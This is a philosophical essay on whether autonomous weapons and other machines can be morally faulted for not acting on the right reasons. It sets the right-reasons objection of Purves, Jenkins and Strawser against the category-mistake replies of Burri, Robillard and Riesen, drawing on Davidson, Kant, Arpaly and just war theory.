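# Is it a category mistake to call a machine morally deficient for not acting on the right reasons?

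## What it means to act for a reason and to be judged morally

Philosophers disagree over whether a machine that always makes the right decision could still be morally flawed. Suppose a program always gives the next free hospital bed to the patient who ought to have it. According to the right-reasons objection, the program's conduct is still morally flawed, because the program does not choose that patient for the reasons that make the choice right, such as her pain or the danger she is in. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser press this objection against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. According to the category-mistake reply, the objection applies a moral standard to a kind of thing that can neither meet nor fail it, as if one faulted the number two for its colour.

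Both sides rely on ideas about reasons and moral judgement that philosophers worked out with human beings in mind.

### Reasons and causes

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. If a joke is funny, that is a normative reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass a guest, that is a reason to keep quiet. What the speaker ought to do depends on which reason is stronger. Philosophers mostly treat normative reasons as facts, so the guest's embarrassment can count against the joke even if the speaker has not thought of it. Some hold, however, that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if she knows it or could know it.

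A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. If a man hoovers early in the morning because the noise will annoy his neighbour, the annoyance is his motivating reason, however poor a reason it is. If the dust then makes him sneeze, the dust explains the sneeze, but he does not sneeze in light of any consideration, and it would be odd to ask him his reason for sneezing.

People can do what the normative reasons favour but be moved by something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), also the source of the joke and hoovering examples, describes a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and children would benefit just as much. She still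 acts for a reason, though a bad one, whereas a machine's decision might turn out to have only causes, like the sneeze. Complaining that a machine acts for the wrong reasons is therefore different from complaining that it acts for none, and the two complaints need different arguments.

### The belief-and-desire account

Most discussion of what it means to act for a reason starts from a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argues that whenever someone does something for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. The term "pro attitude" is deliberately broad, covering desires, moral views, economic prejudices and even passing whims. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason for the action.

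Davidson's example is a man who comes home and flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as a single action that we can describe in several ways. The man's desire and belief explain the action when we describe it as turning on the light, but not when we describe it as alerting the prowler, because he didn't know he was doing that. So a true description of what someone brought about does not show that he did it for a reason that fits the description. Similarly, an onlooker may truly describe the hospital program's output as "giving the bed to the patient in most pain", but this leaves open whether anything like a concern for pain helped produce it.

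Davidson's other main point is that when we say someone acted because of a reason, we are making a claim about causes. A person can have a reason to do something, do it, and yet not do it for that reason. Someone may want to see her sister, know that her sister will be at a party, and go purely for the food. On Davidson's view, the reason she acted on is the belief and desire that caused her to go. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the question, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

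He offered the belief and the attitude only as a necessary condition. In the introduction to the collection, he admits that a later essay, from 1973, contradicts his early hope of stating sufficient conditions for intentional action. So there is no agreed checklist for deciding whether a machine acts for a reason.

Davidson's view that a person's reasons are her mental states is now a minority one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One argument against it uses Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. When Othello deliberates, he thinks about what he believes Desdemona has done, not about his own beliefs. His belief explains the killing to us, but as he sees it, her infidelity is what moves him. Many philosophers therefore hold that a motivating reason is what a person believes, not her mental state of believing it.

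This correction changes less for machines than one might expect. Most accounts still require that the agent believe, or even know, the consideration she acts on, so something without beliefs could not act for a reason on those accounts either. Many philosophers also require that the agent see the consideration as counting in favour of what she does. A man who turns on a radio merely because he is disposed to, and who sees nothing good about having it on, does not seem to be acting for a reason, even though his behaviour is regular. Others object that young children and animals may act for reasons without being able to think of their actions as good. How demanding the requirement is matters a good deal for whether a computer can act for a reason.

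### Moral worth

An action can be right without earning moral credit, because credit also depends on the reason for acting. The classic example is in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, in a passage that *Primary texts for Kantian ethics* gives in English. A shopkeeper charges inexperienced customers, even children, the same prices as everybody else. If he does this only to avoid losing customers, he treats them honestly and does what duty requires, but his action lacks what Kant calls moral worth, the credit an action earns when it is right and done for the reasons that make it right.

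That wording is closer to the views of two recent philosophers than to Kant's. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing when she did it for the relevant moral reasons, meaning the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). Her definition, as Laura Fearnley quotes it in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (2022), is that an action is morally worthy if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify it.

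The match has to be close. Markovits imagines someone who runs into a burning house because a child is trapped inside, but who cares about the child only as a way to get praise and a reward. The child's danger moves him in a sense, but he does not respond to it as the moral reason it is, so he earns no moral credit for the rescue. Philosophers disagree about what he lacks. Some say it is the right kind of desire, and others say it is a kind of knowledge.

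An older view has a different requirement. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) divides the field into those who think a morally worthy act is one done because it is right, and those who think it is one done because of the features that make it right. Arpaly is in the second group, and her best-known case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that this is theft and that he ought to turn Jim in. On one reading of the novel, Huck doesn't turn Jim in because he has come to see him as a person like himself. If so, Arpaly argues, Huck acts for the right reason and deserves praise, though he has no idea that he is doing right. On another reading she considers, Huck helps because of some primitive mechanism inside him, akin to the human weakness for animals with big eyes. Then he would deserve no praise, "because he would not be acting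 for reasons at all". On Arpaly's view, then, someone can deserve praise without much self-knowledge or a correct moral theory, but not when the right result comes from a mechanism that merely happens to produce it.

Kant and Arpaly disagree about what is wrong with the shopkeeper's motive. Kant complains in the *Groundwork* that a motive that is not moral will produce right actions only now and then, and will often produce wrong ones. If unreliability were the only problem, a machine that never erred would escape the complaint. Arpaly denies that unreliability is the problem. She imagines the shopkeeper in a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably lead to right actions. His fair pricing would still seem accidental to her, since what attracts him to it has nothing to do with what makes it right. A defender of the right-reasons objection needs Arpaly's diagnosis, because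 the machine in question is assumed to be reliable.

Arpaly insists that, even on that diagnosis, the shopkeeper has done nothing wrong. She notes that Kant never denies that the shopkeeper does the right thing. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill also held that a motive affects our judgment of the agent but not the morality of the act. An action without moral worth can be entirely right. Showing that it is morally flawed, and not just undeserving of credit, takes a further argument that the formula does not supply.

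### Four judgements about one accident

How we judge an event also depends on what brought it about. Jen Semler, in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), supposes that Tommy destroys Marvin's house and asks whether Tommy has done wrong. The answer depends on whether Tommy is a strong gust of wind, a giraffe, or a man, because only some things are moral agents. A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong; stricter accounts also require that it can be held responsible for them. Semler warns that writers use the term in several further senses and often shift between them. A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, and a toaster is neither.

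We can apply these terms to an accident. A delivery robot driving along a pavement at dusk hits a woman who has crouched to tie her shoe and breaks her wrist.

The outcome is bad because a person is in pain. We can see this without a theory of machines, since it would be just as bad if a falling branch had hit her.

It is harder to say whether the robot *acted wrongly*. If nothing the robot does can be right or wrong, there was a collision and an injury but no wrong act by the robot. Someone else may well have acted wrongly. Perhaps a manager sent the robot out after dark although its camera had never passed a test in poor light.

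Blame is a further step, even among human beings. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a host who serves his guests a cake without knowing that it contains poison. On one view he acts wrongly, because the poison is a conclusive reason against serving the cake, but he is not to blame if his ignorance was no fault of his own. He has an excuse, not a justification. Philosophers who tie a person's reasons to what she knows would say that he was justified as well. The robot's manager could be in the host's position if the supplier had sent her forged test results. Anyone who calls the robot itself blameworthy would have to think that it could have answered for what it did, and could have had or lacked an excuse.

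Finally, the robot may be defective. If its camera cannot pick out a crouching figure at dusk, it has a deficiency, meaning that it lacks a feature it ought to have by some standard that applies to it, in this case the standard for machines on busy pavements. A deficiency need not be anyone's moral failing. A leaking kettle is deficient, but no one resents it. An injury also does not prove that there was a defect. If the woman had fallen into the robot's path too late for any machine to brake, the outcome would have been just as bad even though the robot was working perfectly.

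People often make these judgements together when they talk about accidents, and "the robot was at fault" can express any of the last three. The judgements have to be considered separately for the hospital program, which injures nobody and picks the right patient every time, so the outcome isn't bad. If its choice were wrong because of how the program arrived at it, the shopkeeper's fair prices would seem to be wrong too, which neither Kant nor Mill believed. The remaining charge is that the program is morally deficient. If this means that the program deserves blame, the program has to be a moral agent in the stricter sense. If it means that the program lacks something it ought to have, whoever makes the charge has to name the standard it fails and explain why that standard is a moral one.

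## The objection that machines do right without the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that whoever decides matters of life and death must do so for the right reasons, and that machines fail to meet this standard. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not answer. Critics had mostly complained of faults such as poor targeting, which a later model might not have. They also hoped to find an objection that would not apply to driverless cars, because many people who dislike the weapons look forward to the cars.

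Purves and his co-authors raise two objections, one about acting for reasons and the other about whether a machine could work out what to do. John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), summarises the second as the claim that a weapon can exercise moral judgment only if someone can write moral judgment down as a list of principles, which nobody can do. Purves and his co-authors draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that however subtle the rules were, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. Danaher doubts that a machine needs such a list, because a programmer can also let it infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases.

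The right-reasons objection would remain even if Danaher were correct. Its defenders can grant that the machine handles every hard case and always attacks the right target. They think something would still be wrong.

### The argument in steps

We can set the argument out like this:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must have an attitude of some kind, such as a belief, a desire, or the attitude of taking something to be a reason.
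2. A machine that runs on algorithms has no such attitudes.
3. So the machine does not act for any reason, and therefore does not act for the right ones.
4. Whoever or whatever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
5. So when an autonomous weapon kills, there is a moral flaw even if the killing is justified.
6. There is a moral reason not to deploy something whose killings have this flaw.
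7. So there is a moral reason not to deploy autonomous weapons.

For the first step, Purves and colleagues cite T. M. Scanlon's view that taking something as a reason is basically having a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of acting. They also mention Mark Schroeder, who thinks that when someone takes a consideration as a reason, it strikes her as salient, so she finds herself thinking about it. Purves and colleagues hold that artificial intelligence can have neither attitude.

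More people will dispute the claim that nothing running on algorithms has beliefs or desires. Robert Sparrow, whose 2007 paper on killer robots started much of this debate, assumed that such weapons would have desires, beliefs and values in at least a loose sense, and Purves and colleagues say they mean to contradict him. They have in mind quite limited weapons, which make sophisticated decisions about targets but cannot play chess or diagnose an illness. An objection that no engineering could answer has to deny beliefs to every possible machine that runs on algorithms, which is harder than denying them to a device like that. Arandjelović (2023), in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, complains that they don't justify this broader claim. He thinks a reason is just a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, and that it makes no difference whether neurons or artificial networks hold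 it.

Even if the machine acts for no reasons, no moral conclusion follows unless it ought to have acted for some. Purves and colleagues say they could restate their objection in Markovits's terms, as the claim that autonomous weapons are morally problematic because they cannot perform morally worthy actions. But an action can lack moral worth and still be entirely right, as Kant's shopkeeper shows, so the restatement doesn't establish a flaw. They need independent support for the requirement to kill only for the right reasons, and they look for it in the example of two imaginary soldiers and in the ethics of war.

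### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

A man has a racist hatred of the people of a neighbouring country. That country invades his own, so his side has a just cause, and he eagerly joins the army. He kills scores of enemy soldiers out of hatred, but he never attacks a civilian or uses more force than the rules of war allow.

Most people would be uneasy about sending this man to fight. Purves and colleagues think the likely explanation is that he acts for the wrong reasons, even though he obeys the rules. If so, a killing can be morally objectionable because of the killer's reasons, even when the victim was a legitimate target. They extend this judgement to autonomous weapons, which would not act for the right reasons either.

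The case of the racist soldier may not extend to machines, because a machine does not hate anyone, and what disturbs us about the racist may be his contempt for the people he kills. The second soldier avoids this difficulty. He is a sociopath, completely unmoved by the harm he does. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders, and fights in the same sort of defensive war under the same rules. If it would still be wrong to send him, hatred cannot explain why, but the absence of moral reasons might.

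The sociopath is more like a machine than the racist is, but he kills because he loves following orders, which is a reason, though not a moral one. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, takes the case to cover someone with no reasons at all and describes the sociopath as killing indiscriminately, although the man in the story distinguishes carefully between soldiers and civilians. The case supports the claim that people should not kill for reasons that leave morality out. It doesn't settle how we should judge something that has no reasons, and we don't criticize other things that happen without reasons, such as sneezes, for being badly motivated.

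The unease may have other explanations. The sociopath follows the rules only because his orders do, and we may suspect that he would carry out a massacre just as calmly if ordered to. Arandjelović reports a similar point from Susanne Burri, that a superior officer keeps the sociopath in line, whereas the machine is supposed to be morally reliable on its own. The story includes no criminal orders, but it is hard not to worry about them anyway.

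Purves and colleagues assume that sociopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, but they acknowledge that the evidence also fits the view that sociopaths recognise moral facts and are not moved by them. On that view, a sociopath can see that his victim's suffering matters and ignore it, which a machine cannot do on Purves and colleagues' own account.

Real armies already contain some sociopaths because recruiters cannot screen all of them out. Purves and colleagues reply that foreseeing that a few will get in differs from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to war. A government that deployed autonomous weapons would be adopting a policy. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the example from a criticism of how a soldier kills to a criticism of what a government chooses to do.

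### Right intention in just war theory

They also draw support from just war theory, a long tradition of thought about when a country may go to war and how it may fight. Going to war requires a just cause, such as defence against invasion. Traditionally it also requires right intention, which means that those who go to war must do so because of the just cause and not use it as a pretext for, say, seizing a neighbour's oil. Purves and colleagues trace this idea back to Augustine. If the tradition is correct, at least one part of the ethics of war requires people to act for the right reasons as well as do what the situation calls for.

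The condition normally applies to the people who take a country to war, and nobody proposes to let a weapon do that. Purves and colleagues therefore extend it to each soldier's conduct during the fighting. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that this goes beyond the traditional theory, although Purves and colleagues can appeal to later writers, including Thomas Nagel. He argued that hostility is a relation between persons, so even in war we can justify attacking someone only by facts about that person, not by the attack's good results alone.

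Dombrovszki resists the extension because soldiers fight under orders. He argues that their commanders carry the responsibility, so it may be enough for the commanders to have the right intention when they give the orders. Purves and colleagues answer a similar objection with the example of a police officer on duty. She also acts in an official role, but we still think her intentions matter when we judge her actions. They add that a state can make bad motives official, for example by adopting a policy of deploying racist soldiers.

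The police officer example may not show what they want it to show. One reason to care about her intentions is that she has a lot of discretion, and a bigoted officer will use it to stop and search the wrong people. *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, a direct reply to their argument, generalises this point. It grants that reasons matter when people decide to enter a war or to kill in one, but only because people's reasons greatly affect how they act. If that is right, a bad motive matters because it makes bad behaviour more likely, and this concern would not apply to a machine that never misbehaves.

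Some philosophers reject the right intention condition even for the decision to go to war. Janzen (2016), in *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition*, argues that it is not essential to judging whether a war is just. If a government drives out an invader only because its leaders want to win the next election, the leaders deserve no admiration, but it seems odd to tell the citizens that their country should not have defended them. Anyone who agrees with Janzen will not think that the just war tradition supports requiring right intention of individual soldiers, let alone of the machines they use.

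### What the objection would rule out

Purves and colleagues think there is a strong *pro tanto* reason against letting autonomous weapons decide matters of life and death, but they do not call for an absolute ban. Stronger reasons can outweigh a pro tanto reason, but they do not cancel it. If I break a promise to meet a friend so that I can take a stranger to hospital, the promise still counts for something, which is why I owe my friend an explanation.

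Danaher imagines a human soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and makes mistakes, selecting the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A machine cannot be guided by moral reasons, but it selects the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Purves and colleagues allow that a weapon could be enough of a moral improvement on human soldiers to outweigh their objection, so they could accept that a commander should send the machine, but they would say that she gives up something of moral importance when she does.

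Purves and colleagues apply their objection to landmines too. An ordinary landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it, child or soldier, while an autonomous one might be able to tell them apart. Purves and colleagues concede that their objection counts against only the autonomous mine, because only that mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They also say that the autonomous mine would be a moral improvement because it would spare civilians, and that we have to weigh this against the objection. Still, it is uncomfortable that giving a mine the ability to spare children should also give it a moral flaw. The ordinary mine acts for no reasons either, so to object only to the autonomous one, Purves and colleagues need the further claim that choosing a target brings a duty to choose it for the right reasons, and that this duty can exist even where nothing is capable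 of fulfilling it.

Some attacks on the claim fail because it is only pro tanto. Madock imagines a war in which both countries keep all their people at home and send machines to fight each other in an area without civilians, so nobody dies. Madock argues that such a war would surely be permissible, yet the right-reasons objection condemns it because the machines still act for no reasons. But Purves and colleagues object to machines that make decisions about life and death, and the machines in this war only destroy other machines. Even if the objection did apply, the advantage of a war without casualties could easily outweigh it. Madock's example refutes the view that deploying such weapons is always wrong, but Purves and colleagues don't hold that view.

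Driverless cars are a harder case for the objection's defenders. A car may sometimes have to "choose" between hitting one person and hitting another, and it would have no better reasons for its choice than a weapon would. Dombrovszki recounts two replies from the defenders. The first is that people build cars for peaceful purposes, so lethal choices are not part of a car's ordinary work. The second is that a car will rarely face such choices, whereas a weapon will face them all the time. Dombrovszki answers that the number of lethal choices cannot settle the matter unless someone says how many are acceptable. He also thinks that a weapon in a just war has a respectable purpose, which is to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner.

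Neither reply addresses whether the car acts for the right reasons when it does face a lethal choice. Purves and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they say they would not be very worried if their argument also ruled out driverless cars. They write that any machine that makes morally serious decisions should have to meet a high standard, and that perhaps no machine could. This position is consistent, but it gives up on finding an objection that applies only to weapons.

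### Whether reasons make an act impermissible

The soldiers and the tradition of right intention both raise an older dispute about whether a person's motive affects what she may do. Many philosophers agree with Mill that it mostly does not. Judith Jarvis Thomson illustrates this in her essay *Self-Defense* (1991). A pilot in a just war asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on what he would be intending when he dropped the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the likely casualties, and he can't learn about those by examining his own intentions.

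Scanlon takes a similar line in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He separates whether an act is permissible from what it means, which does depend on the agent's reasons. If this is correct, the racist soldier's act is permissible but has an ugly meaning, and we can condemn him for that without saying that the killing was forbidden. *Deploying Racist Soldiers* accuses Purves and colleagues of missing this distinction by mistaking what makes an agent good for what makes an act good.

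Their best answer uses an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, which Dombrovszki quotes. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, while giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The purpose changes what kind of act it is, and a generous act has a value that a spiteful one lacks. Perhaps a soldier who kills with a proper sense of what he is doing also performs a different and better act than one who kills for fun.

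That seems true of the two soldiers, but the flowers example is less helpful with machines. The spiteful giver was free to give Mary flowers, so changing the kind of act need not change whether it is permissible. Suppose the flowers arrive because of an error in a florist's computer. Nobody has been generous or spiteful. We would normally say that there was no gift, not that the delivery was an act of giving that fell short of generosity.

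Some philosophers tie rightness more closely to motive. Purves and colleagues mention Michael Slote, whose approach implies that an act is right only if it is virtuously motivated, and they say their own discussion of right intention defends the view that such intention is necessary for acting rightly. The argument is much easier to make on that view. But if they apply it to ordinary life, the shopkeeper does not act rightly when he charges a child the fair price, which is hard to believe. They could restrict it to killing, on the ground that a person about to be killed has a claim to be taken seriously by the killer. Nagel's idea that hostility is a relation between persons fits this well, and even Scanlon allows special cases in which people owe one another certain attitudes. The restricted view is the most plausible basis for the objection, but it concerns what people owe each other, and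 it takes more argument to show that a machine could owe anyone anything.

### Whether human soldiers meet the standard

Machines are faulted for not killing for the right reasons, but Arandjelović doubts that soldiers do either. He thinks few soldiers really understand the moral case for sending them into combat, and that professional soldiers have handed over their judgement about whether to fight to an institution with a poor moral record. If such a soldier kills for a good cause, Arandjelović thinks, his reasons usually match the cause only by accident. That would put many soldiers in the same position as the shopkeeper.

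Arandjelović cites other philosophers for this and offers no survey of soldiers' motives. His standard is also demanding. A conscript who knows little about the war's origins may still fire because the man in front of him is about to kill his friend, which looks like a good reason. Arpaly's account of Huckleberry Finn suggests that people can respond to the right considerations without being able to explain the wider moral situation. Arandjelović's argument therefore makes it doubtful that soldiers reliably act for the right reasons, but it doesn't show that they hardly ever do.

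*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites a US Army study from the Iraq War, and describes as staggering both the number of war crimes that soldiers admitted or had seen and not reported, and the extent of their ignorance about what a war crime is. These findings support the case that a machine's better behavior might outweigh the objection, but they provide less evidence about the motives of the soldiers who kept to the rules.

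Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, draws a stronger conclusion from the fact that soldiers are not ideal. He allows that regular troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but they might act for wrong ones, and a machine with no reasons cannot. He thinks sending the machine is morally preferable. If reasons for acting were all that mattered, only ideal soldiers would be a better choice.

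Young's conclusion depends on how much worse it is to kill for a bad reason than to kill for none. Someone who valued the right reasons very highly might still prefer an army in which most soldiers act on them and a few kill for bad reasons to an army of machines. Purves and colleagues do not rank killing for a bad reason against killing for none, and their example of two soldiers does not settle the ranking, since both soldiers have reasons. But they can say that human soldiers are at least capable of acting for the right reasons. An officer can train soldiers to see the enemy as people and discipline those who enjoy killing. On their account, no amount of training would enable a machine to act for the right reasons.

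### The machine, the killing or the decision to deploy

It is unclear what Purves and colleagues are criticizing. They write that autonomous weapons "would not be acting for the right reasons", which sounds like a criticism of the weapons. They call the weapons' decisions morally deficient even when they are correct, which sounds like a criticism of the killing. They conclude that there is a reason against deploying the weapons, which is advice to a government.

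One of these criticisms can apply where another does not. Suppose that a commander sends an autonomous weapon to stop a column of tanks that is about to shell a town. She wants to save the people in the town, and she has thought hard about the lives of the tank crews. If the weapon is only her means of attack, like a missile, then she is the killer, and she kills for the right reasons. The killing lacks the right reasons only if the weapon is the killer. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, sees the same problem in a related argument. He thinks the strongest case that such weapons disrespect the enemy depends on treating the robot itself as the killer. If the killers are the people who order it into action, he argues, the case has to rest on conventions about what counts as respectful treatment.

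One could instead blame the commander for handing over a decision she should have made herself, and Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later moved in that direction in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. But this is a different objection. The commander has beliefs and desires and may have excellent reasons for what she does, so the steps about algorithms and attitudes no longer show that anyone acted without the right reasons. They show at most that she relied on something that cannot have such reasons, and we still need to know why she should not have done so.

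Purves and colleagues come close to raising the difficulty themselves in a note to their discussion of what a driverless car should do if it has to hit somebody. They say the question may seem as confused as asking what an avalanche should do, and they suggest two more precise questions: which movement of the car would lead to a morally better outcome, and what the programmers should have designed it to do. They still talk about what machines should do because it is simpler and, they think, coherent.

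The two replacement questions make sense, but neither supports a complaint about the car's reasons. One is about which outcome is better, which doesn't depend on what produces it, and the other is about the programmers' design choices. We also can't assume that programmers should make the car do whatever a person in its place ought to do. Francis and Karhu (2023) argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a human to do. Purves and colleagues can say that the car itself ought to have had better reasons only if they keep the original question, so they have to explain why it makes more sense to ask it about a car than about an avalanche.

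## The reply that the objection misapplies moral judgement

Purves and colleagues object to killings by autonomous weapons because the weapons do not act for the right reasons, but they also hold that the weapons cannot act for any reason. Defenders of the category-mistake reply think these claims conflict, because a machine that cannot act for reasons is no more at fault for lacking good ones than an avalanche is.

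### The argument and the premise it depends on

The reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Failing to act for the right reasons is a fault only in something that can act for reasons.
2. A machine that runs on algorithms cannot act for reasons.
3. So it is not a fault in such a machine that it fails to act for the right reasons.

The claim that algorithms do not act for reasons comes from Purves and colleagues, so a defender of the reply can use it against them without believing it. Some critics, including Arandjelović, think that machines do act for reasons, but accepting this would not save the objection. We would still have to find out what a given machine's reasons were, and they might be good. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that no engineering could answer, but better engineering might well give a machine better reasons.

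The dispute is therefore about the premise that something can be at fault for not acting for the right reasons only if it can act for reasons at all. Ordinary criticism seems to work this way. We call an adult who never thanks anyone ungrateful, but not a newborn baby who does not thank the midwife. The relevant capacity is a general one, not what somebody can manage at a given moment. A soldier in a rage may be unable to think about the man he is shooting, but he can usually think about other people, so he is still open to criticism under this premise.

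The premise is also fairly modest. Someone can accept it and still reject the restriction principle, according to which every kind of moral judgement applies only to things that can act on reasons or be held responsible. The premise leaves open whether a commander does wrong by sending the machine, and whether a killing can be flawed when the thing that carried it out is not.

### Burri on sociopaths, respect and moral worth

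Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that an autonomous weapon's decision to attack is always morally flawed simply because a weapon made it. She wants to dispose of this worry so that it does not distract from the problems she considers genuine. According to Arandjelović's summary of her chapter, she observes that Purves and colleagues never explain why the right reasons should matter in something that always decides correctly, so she tries out three explanations on their behalf.

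One argument is that the weapon resembles a sociopathic soldier. Burri answers that only the sociopath needs a superior to control his behaviour. This answer concerns reliability, and it would hold even if the weapon could act for reasons.

Another explanation is that a weapon that cannot reason kills people without respecting them. Burri agrees that this would be a good objection to a killer capable of reasoning, but she concludes that it does not apply to the weapon, because Purves and colleagues themselves say that the weapon cannot reason. She gives the same answer to what she calls a Kantian idea, that actions done for the right reasons have moral worth because the will behind them is unconditionally valuable. If the weapon has no reasons, it has no will that could be good or bad.

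Burri's answer is more convincing about moral worth than about respect. Moral worth is a kind of credit, and nobody suffers if a machine earns none, but people owe each other respect. Suppose a hospital owes a patient an explanation of her operation and sends a surgeon who doesn't speak her language. The surgeon isn't being rude when he fails to explain, but the hospital still hasn't given her the explanation it owed her. Similarly, an enemy soldier might have a claim not to be killed by anything that can't take his life seriously. A weapon that killed him would not be at fault for lacking this ability, but the soldier would still have a complaint against somebody. Purves and colleagues would need to show that soldiers have such a claim, but Burri's answer, at least as Arandjelović reports it, does not rule it out.

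Arandjelović also thinks Burri is wrong here, but for a different reason. He regards respect for life as a leftover from religious morality that has lost its foundations. He calls the Kantian idea vacuous because he thinks value always implies a possible exchange, as when a buyer and a seller agree on what a house is worth. If he is right, the standard is a bad one for human soldiers too, and there is no need to ask whether it applies to machines. But his argument about value is too quick, because Kant held that things with dignity, unlike things with a price, can't be exchanged for something equivalent. The way people price houses doesn't refute that distinction, although one can still reject it.

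Burri herself thinks that a killer's reasons can make a killing better. In a passage that Arandjelović quotes, she says that when a soldier on the just side runs very little risk, the morally best killing is one in which he feels the weight of the decision and kills "with empathy and for the right reasons". So she and Purves and colleagues disagree about whether a killing without those reasons is flawed or only less good than the best. A sandwich from a vending machine, for example, is less good than one made by a friend in that it lacks the friend's kindness, but there is nothing wrong with it. For a commander who could safely send either a soldier or a weapon, however, the difference may not matter much. If Burri is right about the best killing, the commander seems to have some reason to send the soldier, and Purves and colleagues claim little more than that.

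When she discusses whether anyone could hold a weapon responsible, she also suggests that weapons with goals and desires of their own might suffer if thwarted. Arandjelović doubts that she means this, since she would then have to worry much more about creating such weapons. If she does mean it, the category-mistake reply would not cover those weapons, because a weapon with real desires and beliefs might be able to act for reasons, and we could then ask whether its reasons were the right ones.

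### Robillard's dilemma

Burri accepts that weapons make decisions but denies that those decisions are always flawed. Michael Robillard doubts that weapons make decisions at all. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he accuses Purves and colleagues of incoherently treating the weapon as making genuine decisions but not being responsible for them. He makes the same accusation against Sparrow, who had argued that such weapons create a "responsibility gap" because it would be unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible for the deaths the weapon causes, and it makes no sense to hold the weapon responsible.

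Robillard replies that the weapon either is a genuine agent or is not. If it is, it can guide itself by moral reasons and is responsible for its decisions. It would then also have rights, or at least interests we ought to consider. Robillard points out in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that we might seriously wrong such a weapon by switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars.

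If the weapon is not an agent, the responsibility belongs to the people who designed, built and used it, to the extent that each knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like the unforeseeable failure of any other equipment. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) says he does not believe any machine will ever be conscious, however powerful. He thinks an autonomous weapon is really a very complicated joint action by human beings.

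Robillard developed most of this argument against Sparrow, but it also applies to the right-reasons objection. Purves and colleagues object to the autonomous landmine because it chooses whom to kill. Robillard can ask what they mean by "chooses". If the mine chooses as a person does, it has beliefs and can act for reasons, which Purves and colleagues deny. If it only sorts people by weight and gait and explodes under some of them, it has not made a choice for which it should have had better reasons. The people who set the sorting rule did make a choice, and their reasons for it can be good or bad.

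He proposes that we judge these weapons as we judge other social institutions. He says it makes no moral difference whether decision procedures take the form of software or of an office full of workers. In such an office, fifty clerks might draw up a list of targets, each checking one item on a form, such as a uniform or the distance to the nearest house. The list might include a man none of them would have picked. We would ask who wrote the forms, whether anyone tested them, and whether a clerk who noticed a mistake could have stopped the attack. It would be odd to ask for the office's motive for picking him.

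People sometimes call a benefits office callous even though every clerk in it is kind. This sounds like the right-reasons objection, but they usually mean that the office's rules take no account of hardship. A weapon's program could be callous in this sense if it gave no weight to civilian deaths. But the weapon that Purves and colleagues imagine always makes the right decision, so its program presumably gives civilian deaths the weight they deserve. The comparison with institutions therefore doesn't help them criticise this weapon, only bad ones, which they could already criticise.

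### Riesen on weapons as extensions of people

Erich Riesen (2022) takes a similar view in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog. He argues that an autonomous weapon cannot commit a war crime and can only malfunction or make mistakes. On his view, a morally autonomous thing must be able to choose the goals and principles it lives by, and weapons get their goals from people. One of his examples is the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area looking for enemy radar and can attack without human supervision. The Harpy selects which radar to attack, but it did not choose the goal of attacking radar.

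Riesen thinks that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser misunderstand the whole problem when they complain that autonomous weapons lack moral judgement. In his view, the weapon's hardware and software extend the moral agency of human beings. People decide in advance what counts as surrender and how many civilian deaths are acceptable in a given situation, and the weapon carries out their decisions. Engineers have to test whether it can do so reliably, because philosophers cannot settle that by reasoning alone. If the weapon worked perfectly, Riesen would have no complaint about the machine itself.

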